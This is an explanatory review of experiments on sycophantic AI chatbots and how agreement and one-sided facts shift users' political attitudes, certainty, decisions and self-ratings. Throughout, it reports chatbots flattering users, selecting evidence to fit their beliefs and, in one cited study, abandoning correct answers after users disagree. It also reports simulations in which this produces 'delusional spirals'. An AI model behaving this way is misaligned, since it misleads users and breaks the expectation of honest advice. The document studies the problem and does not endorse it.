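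### Four kinds of conversation

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people in the US had a short discussion with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate and affirm the participant's view on gun control, and another to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. A third version discussed gun control without special instructions, and the control group's chatbot talked about owning cats and dogs. Participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were of their attitude, before and after the conversation.

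The second experiment repeated this design with 1,019 people and a newer model, GPT-5. Participants discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The third experiment involved 1,183 people and used GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It left out the chatbot that had no instructions. The agreeing and disagreeing chatbots each came in two versions, one that gave facts about the topic and one that only validated or disagreed.

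The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so average support for a policy would be a poor measure of the effect of a chatbot's agreement. If a supporter moves from 80 to 83 on a 100-point scale and an opponent moves from 20 to 17, average support stays at 50, but attitude extremity, the distance from the midpoint, rises from 30 to 33 for both.

### How far attitudes moved

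According to the paper's abstract, agreeing chatbots increased attitude extremity and certainty, and disagreeing chatbots decreased both. But some press coverage reported that disagreeing chatbots reduced neither relative to the control group.

The paper's figures on extremity contradict that coverage. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, quotes a rise of 2.68 percentage points after talking to the agreeing chatbot and a "2.28-point decrease in extremity compared to the control condition" after talking to the disagreeing one. These figures probably come from the gun-control experiment, since Iyer reports them alongside a result for GPT-4, and the later experiments used other models.

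The evidence on certainty is less clear. Iyer quotes a rise of 4.04 points after agreement but no figure for disagreement. It is also unclear from the abstract whether certainty fell relative to the control group or to participants' own earlier ratings. If certainty also fell in the control group, the abstract and the press coverage could both be right. The results may also have varied between experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the study as finding that explicitly agreeing or opposing chatbots "sometimes" shift attitudes.

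The two changes in extremity are similar in size, which one would not expect if people responded only to agreement. If the 2.68-point rise was also measured against the control group, the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots left people 4.96 points apart, and agreement accounts for 54% of that gap. If the rise was measured against participants' earlier ratings, some of it could be drift that also occurred in the control group.

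Even when both effects are measured against the same control group, the experiment was probably too small to show whether they were equal in size. If each group had about 270 people and individual changes in extremity had a standard deviation of 12 points (an invented but plausible figure), each effect would have a margin of error of about 2 points, small enough to detect both. But the difference between their sizes, 0.40 points, would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. This margin is wider because both effects depend on the same control group. If extremity in that group happened to rise by a point, the effect of agreement would look a point smaller and the effect of disagreement a point larger.

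Reinforcing and opposing chatbots also had effects of similar size on how often people agreed in later discussions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026), people talked to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or gave a balanced view, and then discussed the topic with another person. In those discussions, 49% of expressions were agreeable after the reinforcing chatbot, 39% after the balanced one and 31% after the opposing one. The share of disagreeable expressions was between 11% and 14% in all three groups. Compared with the balanced chatbot, reinforcement raised the agreeable share by 10 percentage points and opposition lowered it by 8. However, a balanced chatbot is a less certain baseline than a conversation about pets.

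### Why extremity can understate the effect of disagreement

Extremity measures how far a person's view is from the midpoint but not which side it is on, so a person can change sides without their extremity changing. This matters mainly when the chatbot disagrees, since an agreeing chatbot gives people little reason to change sides.

For example, suppose ten people begin at 70 and talk to a disagreeing chatbot. Nine fall to 67.5 and one falls to 30, which is as far from the midpoint as 70. Their average extremity falls by 2.25 points, almost the same as the decrease Rathje and colleagues found, but their average support falls by 6.25. If an agreeing chatbot instead moves all ten up by 2.7 points, average extremity and support both rise by 2.7. A researcher who looked only at extremity would conclude that agreement had a slightly larger effect, even though disagreement changed average support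 by more than twice as much.

Perhaps few people change sides on abortion or gun control after one short chat, and if so, this correction would be small. The researchers could check by scoring extremity as negative when someone changes sides, which is how Pescetelli and Yeung scored confidence.

The averages also don't show how many people changed. An average rise of 2.68 points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that only one person in ten moved, by about 27 points. Ratings taken before and after a single conversation don't show how long the change lasted.

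### The chatbot without instructions

The researchers had predicted that GPT-4o would make people more extreme even without instructions to agree, but it did not significantly increase their extremity. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the study as finding that standard models had no effect on political attitudes. The increase after agreement came from a chatbot that the researchers had told to agree, so people who discuss politics with an ordinary assistant may not become more extreme.

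An assistant may behave differently with someone it has talked to for months than in a short conversation with a stranger. In a study of five models described by Penn State, four became more agreeable when given context from earlier conversations. The largest increase came when the model had a short profile of the user in its memory. Models also mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views from the context. An assistant with such a profile might behave more like the agreeing chatbot in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, though they didn't test this.

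### Facts changed attitudes and validation made the chat enjoyable

An agreeing chatbot usually tells users that their view is reasonable and also gives them information that supports it. The third experiment separated the two by including chatbots that agreed or disagreed without giving any facts.

When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeing one, but without facts the two groups did not differ significantly. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty. How much people enjoyed the conversations depended instead on validation.

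This suggests that what a chatbot tells people about a political issue matters more than whether it agrees with them. It is also consistent with the distinction between disagreement supported by evidence and disagreement without reasons.

Participants were also sensible to ignore the chatbot's bare agreement or disagreement, whether or not they realised it. The researchers had decided in advance whether each chatbot would agree, so supporters and opponents of gun control were equally likely to be told they had a point. The chatbot's verdict was therefore not evidence for or against any claim about guns (its likelihood ratio was 1), and only the facts it gave could be.

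The results for chatbots that gave no facts are still compatible with a modest effect of validation. With five groups of about 237 people and the same invented standard deviation of 12 points, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The study could easily have missed a true difference of 2 points, which is two-fifths of the 4.96-point gap calculated above. To show that facts mattered, the researchers would need to compare the gap between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots that gave facts with the gap between those that didn't.

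A small gap could also occur if people held their views more firmly after a chatbot disagreed without giving facts, and also became more extreme after one agreed without giving facts. Comparing each group with the people who talked about pets would distinguish this from no effect.

One chatbot's facts may have been stronger evidence than the other's, which makes it hard to judge whether people updated their beliefs evenly. A committed supporter of gun control, for example, has probably heard most of the arguments for it, so an opposing chatbot may have offered more that was new. Equal changes in attitude would mean that people gave disagreement too little weight if the disagreeing chatbot's facts were stronger, and too much if they were weaker.

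### When no attitude is correct

A more extreme attitude is not necessarily a worse one. Someone might rate their support for universal healthcare at 95 out of 100 because they think society should treat every sick person, whatever it costs. If a chatbot moves them to 90 or 100, they become neither more nor less accurate. Researchers also cannot check whether the person's certainty is well calibrated, because the attitude is neither true nor false.

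The disagreeing chatbot made people more moderate, but this is not necessarily an improvement, because a chatbot that gives only opposing facts is as one-sided as one that gives only supporting facts. A supporter of a policy who hears five true facts against it and none in its favour may move closer to the midpoint but have a less balanced picture of the evidence than before.

Political attitudes rest partly on factual claims, such as that waiting periods for buying a gun reduce suicides. Researchers could ask participants before and after a conversation how likely such claims are to be true, and compare their answers with good evidence. They could then distinguish users who became more extreme after learning something true from those who did so after being misled.

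Rathje and colleagues also found that agreeing chatbots increased people's tendency to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This change is easier to call an error. The researchers assigned participants to chatbots at random, so the groups should have been about equally intelligent on average. If two groups' average ratings of their own intelligence differ, at most one can be accurate. The ratings don't show which group was closer to the truth or which individuals overrated themselves. But a short chat about gun control is unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent, so a rise in self-ratings after a flattering conversation is hard to justify.

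### Which chatbot people thought was biased

Participants viewed the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds of chatbot how to respond to the participant's view. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people found sycophantic and objective replies equally neutral, according to *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026).

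Some of this difference in perceived bias could arise without motivated reasoning, because people who are fairly sure of something have a reason to doubt a source that contradicts it. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a factual claim about gun control and thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). By Bayes' rule, the user should conclude that the chatbot is 66% likely to be worthless if it disagrees and 40% likely if it agrees.

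The same user's belief in the claim should still rise from 80% to 90% after agreement and fall from 80% to 63% after disagreement, even though they now think the disagreeing chatbot is probably worthless. So participants can judge a chatbot to be highly biased and still become less extreme after talking to it. Their low opinion of the chatbot is only weak evidence that they ignored what it told them.

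Reasoning like this cannot justify calling a chatbot unbiased just because it agrees, since the user in the example should still think there is a 40% chance that the chatbot is worthless. Participants who thought the agreeing chatbot was unbiased would also have had little reason to wonder which facts it had left out.

### Which chatbot people chose

Given the choice, participants consistently picked an agreeing chatbot over a disagreeing one. When Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) let people choose between AI response styles in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, most similarly chose the sycophantic style. They chose it because it made them feel most understood, not because it gave better advice. This fits the finding that validation made political conversations enjoyable.

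People can prefer agreement to opposition without wanting as much agreement as possible. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed using an ordinary chatbot less when it was made more sycophantic. None of Rathje and colleagues' three experiments tested an assistant that is warm toward users but gives them facts against their view. In the third experiment, the chatbots that validated people and gave facts presented facts on the user's side. If validation drives enjoyment and facts drive attitudes, people might enjoy talking to a warm assistant that gives opposing facts and still change their minds.

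## Thirty economic and social decisions made with AI advice

The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment flattered its users and mostly supported what they were inclined to do, but it also raised points on the other side. People who talked to it made less polarized choices than people who had no chat.

In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each completed ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks came from *Behavioral Attenuation* by Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), a study of how strongly people's choices respond to things like wages and prices. For example, participants might split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimate a tax bill, or name a price they would pay for two bags of coffee. At the end, the researchers picked one task at random for each participant and carried out the participant's decision, so most choices could affect someone's pay.

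After reading each task, participants said which of two directions they were leaning in. They then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or neither, in random order across their ten tasks. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. They had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each chat opened with an editable message describing the task and the participant's leaning.

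### Measuring polarization in a dictator game

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as the gap between the average final choices of people who first leaned in opposite directions. One of their tasks was a dictator game, in which a participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent doubled, but there was a 10% chance that the stranger would never receive it. Participants first said whether they leaned toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".

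The amounts in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| First leaning | Average sent, no chat | Average sent after a chat |
|---|---|---|
| A substantial amount | $1.90 | $1.79 |
| Little or nothing | $0.90 | $1.01 |
| Gap | $1.00 | $0.78 |

The chat narrows the gap by $0.22. To compare tasks measured in dollars, hours or percentages, the researchers divide each change by the standard deviation of choices among people who had no chat. If that standard deviation is $1, polarization falls by 0.22 standard deviations.

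People who had no chat also stated a leaning first, so any general tendency to drift away from a first leaning affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

### Choices moved together while confidence could move apart

Across all 30 tasks, the actual gap also narrowed, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap among people who had no chat. The two groups moved toward each other by similar amounts. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 tasks, but the change met even a lenient standard of statistical significance in only ten. Only the coffee task showed a marginally significant widening.

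Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. The researchers listed 201 considerations that favoured one choice or the other and had another language model record which ones came up in each conversation. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points.

The table compares both chatbots with no chat. Apart from the first row, all figures are in standard deviations.

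| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of considerations supporting the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between final choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap in confidence about which direction is right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Average error in tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
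| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Most of the narrowing disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot, but choices ended up no further apart than without a chat. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on the gap runs from about −0.10 to +0.04 standard deviations, so any average widening was probably small. But the more sycophantic version of GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, while the more sycophantic version of GPT-5.2 widened it by 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

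Across the tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot made people who had leaned in opposite directions diverge in their confidence about the direction, but not in their choices. In the dictator game, for example, the researchers measured this confidence by asking people who had sent more than $1.50 how sure they were that the right amount was above $1.50. Whether a study would have found that this chatbot polarized people therefore depends on whether it measured confidence or choices.

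Certainty about the final choice is harder to interpret because, as in the symptom-checker experiment, it can rise when people change their minds. Conlon and Schwardmann take the rise in certainty as a sign that people found the ordinary chatbot informative. But the more sycophantic version raised certainty at least as much, and its effect on accuracy was less clear. It reduced errors by only 0.04 standard deviations after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, and this reduction was not statistically significant. Greater certainty is therefore weak evidence that people learned something. Batista and Griffiths studied how people can become more certain without getting closer to the truth.

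### What 249 researchers expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to forecast the results. Of these, 85% correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push choices further apart. Only six predicted both that it would bring choices closer together and that sycophancy would weaken this effect.

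The forecasts concerned a slightly different measure. Three tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not, and for these the survey asked about people's certainty that an option was best. This avoids exaggerating small changes of mind, since someone who goes from 55% to 45% sure that cooperating is best may switch their choice. On this measure, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.13 standard deviations rather than the headline 0.22, so more than a third of the headline figure depends on how three of the 30 tasks are scored.

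Even so, only 10% of the researchers predicted a narrowing of 0.13 or more. Those who made separate forecasts for each task expected an average widening of 0.08 standard deviations, and 0.13 in tasks with a moral or social side.

### How a mostly agreeable chatbot could change minds

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its slant. People have probably already thought of reasons for what they want to do, so a reason against it is more likely to be new to them.

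Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a participant is 80% sure that the stock fund will earn more than the savings account over the next year. The chatbot gives two reasons to agree that the participant has already considered, and one new reason to disagree. The familiar reasons have a likelihood ratio of 1, because the 80% already takes them into account. If the new reason has a ratio of 1/2, the participant's odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, a belief of 67%, even though most of the chatbot's reasons supported their view. A more sycophantic chatbot that omitted the opposing reason would have left them at 80%.

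Two conversations in the paper illustrate the difference. Both participants were leaning toward contributing little to a shared fund that would grow and then be split equally among three people. The ordinary chatbot acknowledged the temptation to hold back but pointed out that everyone would end up with less if everyone did so, and that participant contributed $1.61 out of $3. The more sycophantic chatbot encouraged the other participant to trust their instincts, and they contributed nothing. These two cases don't establish what caused the choices, but the overall data fit the same account. Across tasks and chatbots, a 10-point increase in the share of supporting considerations was associated with about 0.11 standard deviations less narrowing.

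If that relationship held beyond the range of the averages, a chatbot that gave only supporting considerations would widen the gap by about 0.2 standard deviations. This might help reconcile the experiment with one by Rathje and colleagues, in which one-sided facts from chatbots made political attitudes more extreme.

The share of supporting considerations also predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's agreement or flattery did. But the more sycophantic instruction increased all of these at once, so the experiment did not vary content and tone separately. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment under way at MIT that makes a similar distinction, adjusting both how far an AI shifts its answer toward the user's belief and how much it flatters or reassures them.

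Conlon and Schwardmann also considered whether people had seen through the flattery and reacted against it. In that case, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap more, but it narrowed the gap less. Another possibility was that chatting had simply made choices more random. This could have pulled extreme answers toward the middle, but it should not have made answers more accurate. The researchers did find some sign of added randomness in the three tasks with only two options.

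Extra thinking time is harder to rule out. People who had no chat went straight to their final decision, while chats lasted three minutes on average. The researchers point out that the gap narrowed no more in tasks where people took longer, and that the narrowing depended on what the chatbot said. But people got the same amount of extra time with both chatbots, so comparing the two isolates the effect of added sycophancy. It cannot show how much of the ordinary chatbot's effect came from the information it gave. Three minutes of thought alone might narrow the gap, and the more sycophantic chatbot might then cancel that benefit. A group that spent three minutes writing about the decision without an AI would help settle this.

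### Other models and what users want

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the modified version. Models released since 2024 showed no clear trend toward more sycophancy. The comparison covers only first replies from models available by spring 2026, so it does not show how they behave late in a long conversation.

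Users liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. The underlying model mattered more, as users rated GPT-5.2 more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points.

Ibrahim et al. found a stronger preference for agreement when people discussed their own problems, with 54.6% of participants choosing the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one and a challenging one. The two results are compatible if ordinary assistants already give people about as much validation as they want. People may also want more validation when discussing a troubled friendship than when asking for a tax estimate.

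Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people sought AI advice mainly on decisions where it polarized them, a habit that could still harm them. Participants were most interested in AI help with complex tasks and tasks that had a correct answer. The ordinary chatbot also narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among less frequent users.

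### Weak leanings and stronger convictions

Participants had only just read about each decision when they stated a leaning, and many may not have held it firmly. In every experiment Enke and colleagues ran, most people admitted some doubt that their choice was the best one for them. Leanings in the AI experiment predicted final choices well, so they were not arbitrary. But because participants reported which way they leaned and not how strongly, the researchers cannot tell whether the chatbot moved people with strong leanings or mainly those who were nearly undecided.

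Few of the tasks involved anything personal. People may be proud of their generosity, but hardly anyone's self-image depends on how they would divide water between two growing seasons. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects where identity or self-image is at stake.

The paper's own moral and social tasks offer limited reassurance. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in them by 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about −0.21 to +0.07. The paper reports narrowing in both moral and non-moral tasks, on the grounds that the difference between them was not statistically significant, but the gap may not have narrowed in the moral ones.

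A later experiment on generosity leaves the same question open. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The AI adviser affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

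These differences were not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with the AI having lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice. Averages would also hide any polarization, because opposite changes cancel out. Maier and colleagues asked for a first preference only from people who were about to receive advice, so they cannot compare the gap between generous and less generous people who had a chat with the same gap among those who did not.

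The AI's suggestions in that experiment seem to have depended heavily on the user. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. An AI that adapts this much may give people little new information about how generous to be.

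The chats in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were brief, about nine messages each, and participants could earn a bonus for staying engaged. The narrowing did not fade over the ten tasks, but each task was a new decision. Someone who discusses the same grievance with an assistant every evening may respond differently.

Ibrahim et al. followed 1,364 people for three weeks, assigning some to no AI and asking the others to have 12 conversations about personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. People's certainty in their own perspective stayed flat or fell slightly. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. This fits the idea that challenges lower certainty better than the idea that agreement raises it, although comparing the challenging and neutral groups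 directly would be a better test. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, and participants discussed a range of topics, so the study does not show what happens when an assistant supports the same belief for weeks.

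## How validation can mislead a user who has no bias

An assistant that keeps supporting the same belief can make a user almost certain of it, even if the user weighs every piece of evidence correctly. The user only has to wrongly assume that the assistant would have shown them the same evidence whatever they believed. Batista and Griffiths derive this result mathematically and test part of it on people. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulate longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026).

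### Examples drawn to fit the user's belief

Take the user who is 80% sure that films are getting longer. Suppose that a new film is longer than a similar old one in 60% of comparisons if films are getting longer, and in only 40% if they are getting shorter. A comparison in which the new film is longer then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and one in which the old film is longer has a ratio of 40/60, or 1/1.5.

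If 100 such users each tell a chatbot what they think, 80 say "longer" and 20 say "shorter", because Batista and Griffiths assume that people state a hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. The chatbot gives each user a comparison drawn as if that user were right. Of the 80 who said "longer", 48 hear about a longer new film, as do 8 of the 20 who said "shorter". Belief in "longer" rises to 86% among these 56 users and falls to 73% among the other 44, so the average stays at 80%.

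The average belief stays at 80% whether films are getting longer or shorter, so the group has learned nothing. An honest chatbot would take its comparisons from the real world. If films were getting shorter, only 40 of the 100 users would hear about a longer new film. Average belief would fall to 78% after one reply and keep falling after later ones.

The general proof is short. Let p(h) be the user's belief in a hypothesis, p(d|h) the probability of an example if that hypothesis is true, and p(d) how often the user expects to see the example overall. Bayes' rule gives a new belief of p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d). The average over all the examples that the sycophantic chatbot might show is:

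average new belief = Σ p(d) × [p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h)

The first p(d) is how often the chatbot shows the example, and the second is how often the user expects it. They cancel because the chatbot draws its examples from the user's own beliefs, and the remaining terms add up to the old belief. An honest chatbot shows examples as often as they occur in the world, so the two p(d) terms don't cancel.

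Individual users move away from 80%. Someone who keeps saying "longer" will hear about six supporting comparisons for every four opposing ones, and will become more than 99% sure after about 40 comparisons on average. If users choose what to say before each reply, with a probability of saying "longer" that matches their current belief, about 80 of the 100 will end up almost certain that films are getting longer, and the other 20 will end up almost certain of the opposite.

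The unchanged average depends on the assumption that people sometimes state the view they think less likely. If all 100 users said "longer", their average belief would rise, which would bring them closer to the truth only if films really were getting longer. The growing certainty doesn't depend on that assumption. It also doesn't require confirmation bias, since these users give opposing comparisons full weight. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) makes a similar point about advocates who choose which evidence to reveal. A person who takes the visible evidence at face value can follow Bayes' rule exactly but have a wrong model of how the advocates selected that evidence.

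### A number puzzle with five chatbots

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. They stated a hypothesis three times, each time rating from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Before the second and third guesses, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence.

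| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a list of even-number sequences, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the guess, such as 2-8-14 for "increases by 2" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit the guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2" | 8.4% |
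| Default | No instructions | 5.9% |

Confirming examples can be very persuasive to someone who thinks the chatbot picked them at random. If the numbers go up to 100, there are 125,000 sequences of three even numbers, but only 48 of them rise by 2 each time. A random draw from all 125,000 would almost never produce one of those 48, so 8-10-12 seems to favour the narrower rule by about 2,600 to 1. But the confirming chatbot would have shown one of the 48 to anyone who guessed the narrower rule, whichever rule was true, so the example's likelihood ratio was actually 1.

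Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the random one. So contrary examples changed confidence more than supportive ones, the opposite of the pattern reported elsewhere.

This comparison doesn't show that people generally respond more to disagreement, because one counterexample can refute a rule that no number of confirming examples could prove. Confidence also had limited room to rise, since the random group's average must have started at 56.8 points or higher to fall by that much. And someone who replaced "increases by 2" with a tentative "even numbers" would have reported less confidence in a better answer.

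People found the rule less often with disconfirming examples than with random ones. The 15-point difference is unlikely to be chance, since the margin of error is about 11 points with about 100 people in each group. The reason may be that a disconfirming sequence like 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still rises in equal steps, so a participant could easily move on to another wrong rule. A sequence like 40-6-18 would rule out every hypothesis about rising numbers. A chatbot designed to contradict people also chooses its examples according to what they believe, and its advantage over the confirming chatbot was not statistically significant (5.7 points, 95% confidence interval −2.9 to 14.5).

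The random group's lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because 16.1% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. The people who left may have found the puzzle hardest. But even if the same share of the random group gave no final guess, and all of them would have guessed wrong, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that a default chatbot and one told to confirm people's guesses have statistically equivalent effects, but they counted any difference in discovery rates smaller than 11.9 percentage points as negligible. By that standard, the 8.2-point difference between the default and disconfirming chatbots, which they treat as real, would be negligible too. The evidence that discovery rates were lower with the default chatbot than with random examples is much stronger, with a difference of 23.6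 points and a confidence interval from 13.2 to 34.0.

Praise alone didn't seem to be the problem, since people found the rule at least as often with the agreeable chatbot as with the default one. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot's facts moved political attitudes more than its validation did. However, the puzzle doesn't rule out bias among participants, because people with confirmation bias would also have become more confident after seeing examples that fitted their guess.

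### A hundred rounds of conversation

Two new sequences are too few to show where a long conversation might lead, but Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and initially gives each possibility a 50% chance. In the simulation, vaccines are safe.

In each round, the user states an opinion, chosen at random with probability proportional to how strongly they currently believe it. The chatbot looks up two facts and reports one, and the user updates their belief by Bayes' rule. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion they just stated, whether or not it is true. The sycophancy rate is the probability that the chatbot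 is sycophantic in a given round. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 rates from 0 to 1.

Suppose 60% of the facts point to safety if vaccines are safe, and 40% do if they are dangerous. Each fact then shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 toward the side it supports. If a user starts at even odds, believes the chatbot is impartial, and hears 12 more facts pointing to danger than to safety, the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous rise to 1.5^12, or about 130:1. That is a belief of 99.2%, compared with 98.9% if the difference were 11 facts.

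Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user's confidence in the false claim passes 99% at any point. An impartial chatbot can cause one by chance, but with these numbers that would happen in fewer than 8 conversations out of 1,000. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, it happens in half of conversations. The user's first few opinions are close to random, and the chatbot then reinforces whichever view the user happens to lean toward.

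Even a chatbot with a sycophancy rate of 10% produced significantly more spirals than an impartial one. To separate sycophancy from inaccuracy, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up facts equally often but chose them at random. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot because its false facts did not depend on what the user had said.

The simulation cannot show how often this happens to real users. Chandra and colleagues put the sycophancy rate of real models at roughly 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that models in that study behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, and in 14.7% switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. Neither figure measures how often an assistant selects evidence to suit its user.

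### Limiting the chatbot to true facts

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true facts but could choose which ones. Spirals became much less common, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even at a sycophancy rate of 10%.

In the model, a chatbot can mislead a user with true facts. Only 40% of all the facts suggest that vaccines are dangerous, but if the user has just said that they are, at least one of the chatbot's two facts will support that claim 64% of the time. A chatbot that is always sycophantic will then report a supporting fact, so the user hears mostly about danger.

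An undecided user still tends to move toward the truth. Half the time they say that vaccines are safe, and in 84% of those cases the chatbot finds a fact to support them. But once the user is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the facts the chatbot selects push them further from the truth on average.

Choosing between only two facts also limits the chatbot. If it could choose from ten, it would find one that supported the false claim 99.4% of the time. An assistant that searches the web usually has far more to choose from, so requiring it to cite true facts may protect users less than the simulation suggests.

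### Telling the user about sycophancy

In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how sycophantic it is while learning about vaccines. Spirals are far rarer among these informed users. PPC Land notes that the chart of spiral rates used a scale up to 0.6 for trusting users but only 0.015 for informed ones.

Some risk remains because an informed user can't always tell flattery from good evidence. If the chatbot supports them ten times in a row, it may be sycophantic or they may be right. Sycophancy rates between 10% and 50% caused significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot did. Above about 60%, spirals became less common because the sycophancy was easier to detect.

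Probability theory limits how often this can happen. A user who starts out 50% confident in a false claim and has a correct model of the chatbot will pass 99% confidence in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates they consider possible. People who are 99% sure should sometimes be wrong, so a few spirals are compatible with good calibration. In the simulation, sycophancy adds to this risk, but only slightly for informed users.

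An informed user can avoid false certainty without learning the truth. If the chatbot is highly sycophantic, the user discounts almost everything it reports and stays near 50%. A chatbot limited to true facts still misled informed users, and did so more often than one that could make facts up, perhaps because selected facts look more like ordinary evidence.

Real users may make less use of a warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. One group saw a label throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. This group rated the chatbot as 0.11 standard deviations less objective than people who saw no label did. They also felt less in the right by 0.08 standard deviations, but this difference was not statistically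 significant.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, but the two effects are so similar in size that the experiment doesn't show that they differ. The confidence interval for the warnings' effect on how much people felt they were in the right runs from a fall of 0.19 standard deviations to a rise of 0.03. This range includes falls larger than 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had planned to treat as meaningful. The study also tests the simulation only indirectly, because the chatbot mainly endorsed people's conduct and did not select facts for them.

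### How the same user would respond to disagreement

These models explain how validation could make people more certain without motivated reasoning. They do not predict that disagreement will fail to change people's beliefs, because the simulated user responds as strongly to an opposing fact as to a supporting one.

Disagreement could still seem to have no effect if researchers measured belief change in percentage points. A user who is 99.2% sure that vaccines are dangerous will still be 98.9% sure after hearing one fact that points to safety. An experiment that presented one weak objection could easily miss this change, even though the user gave the objection its full weight. Another fact that points to danger would change the belief even less, raising it to only 99.5%.

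This user would return to 50% after seeing twelve more opposing facts than supporting ones. If an honest source reported facts at random, 60% of them would point to safety, so the user would need to see about 60 facts on average. A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/130 would have the same effect. This assumes that the user trusts the new source as much as they trusted the chatbot.

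*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a different model, in which a user's belief changes continuously as sycophantic feedback pushes them toward greater certainty and their own scepticism pulls them back. When the feedback is strong enough, even a slight initial leaning can grow into a firm belief. Strong outside evidence can also reverse a false belief in this model.

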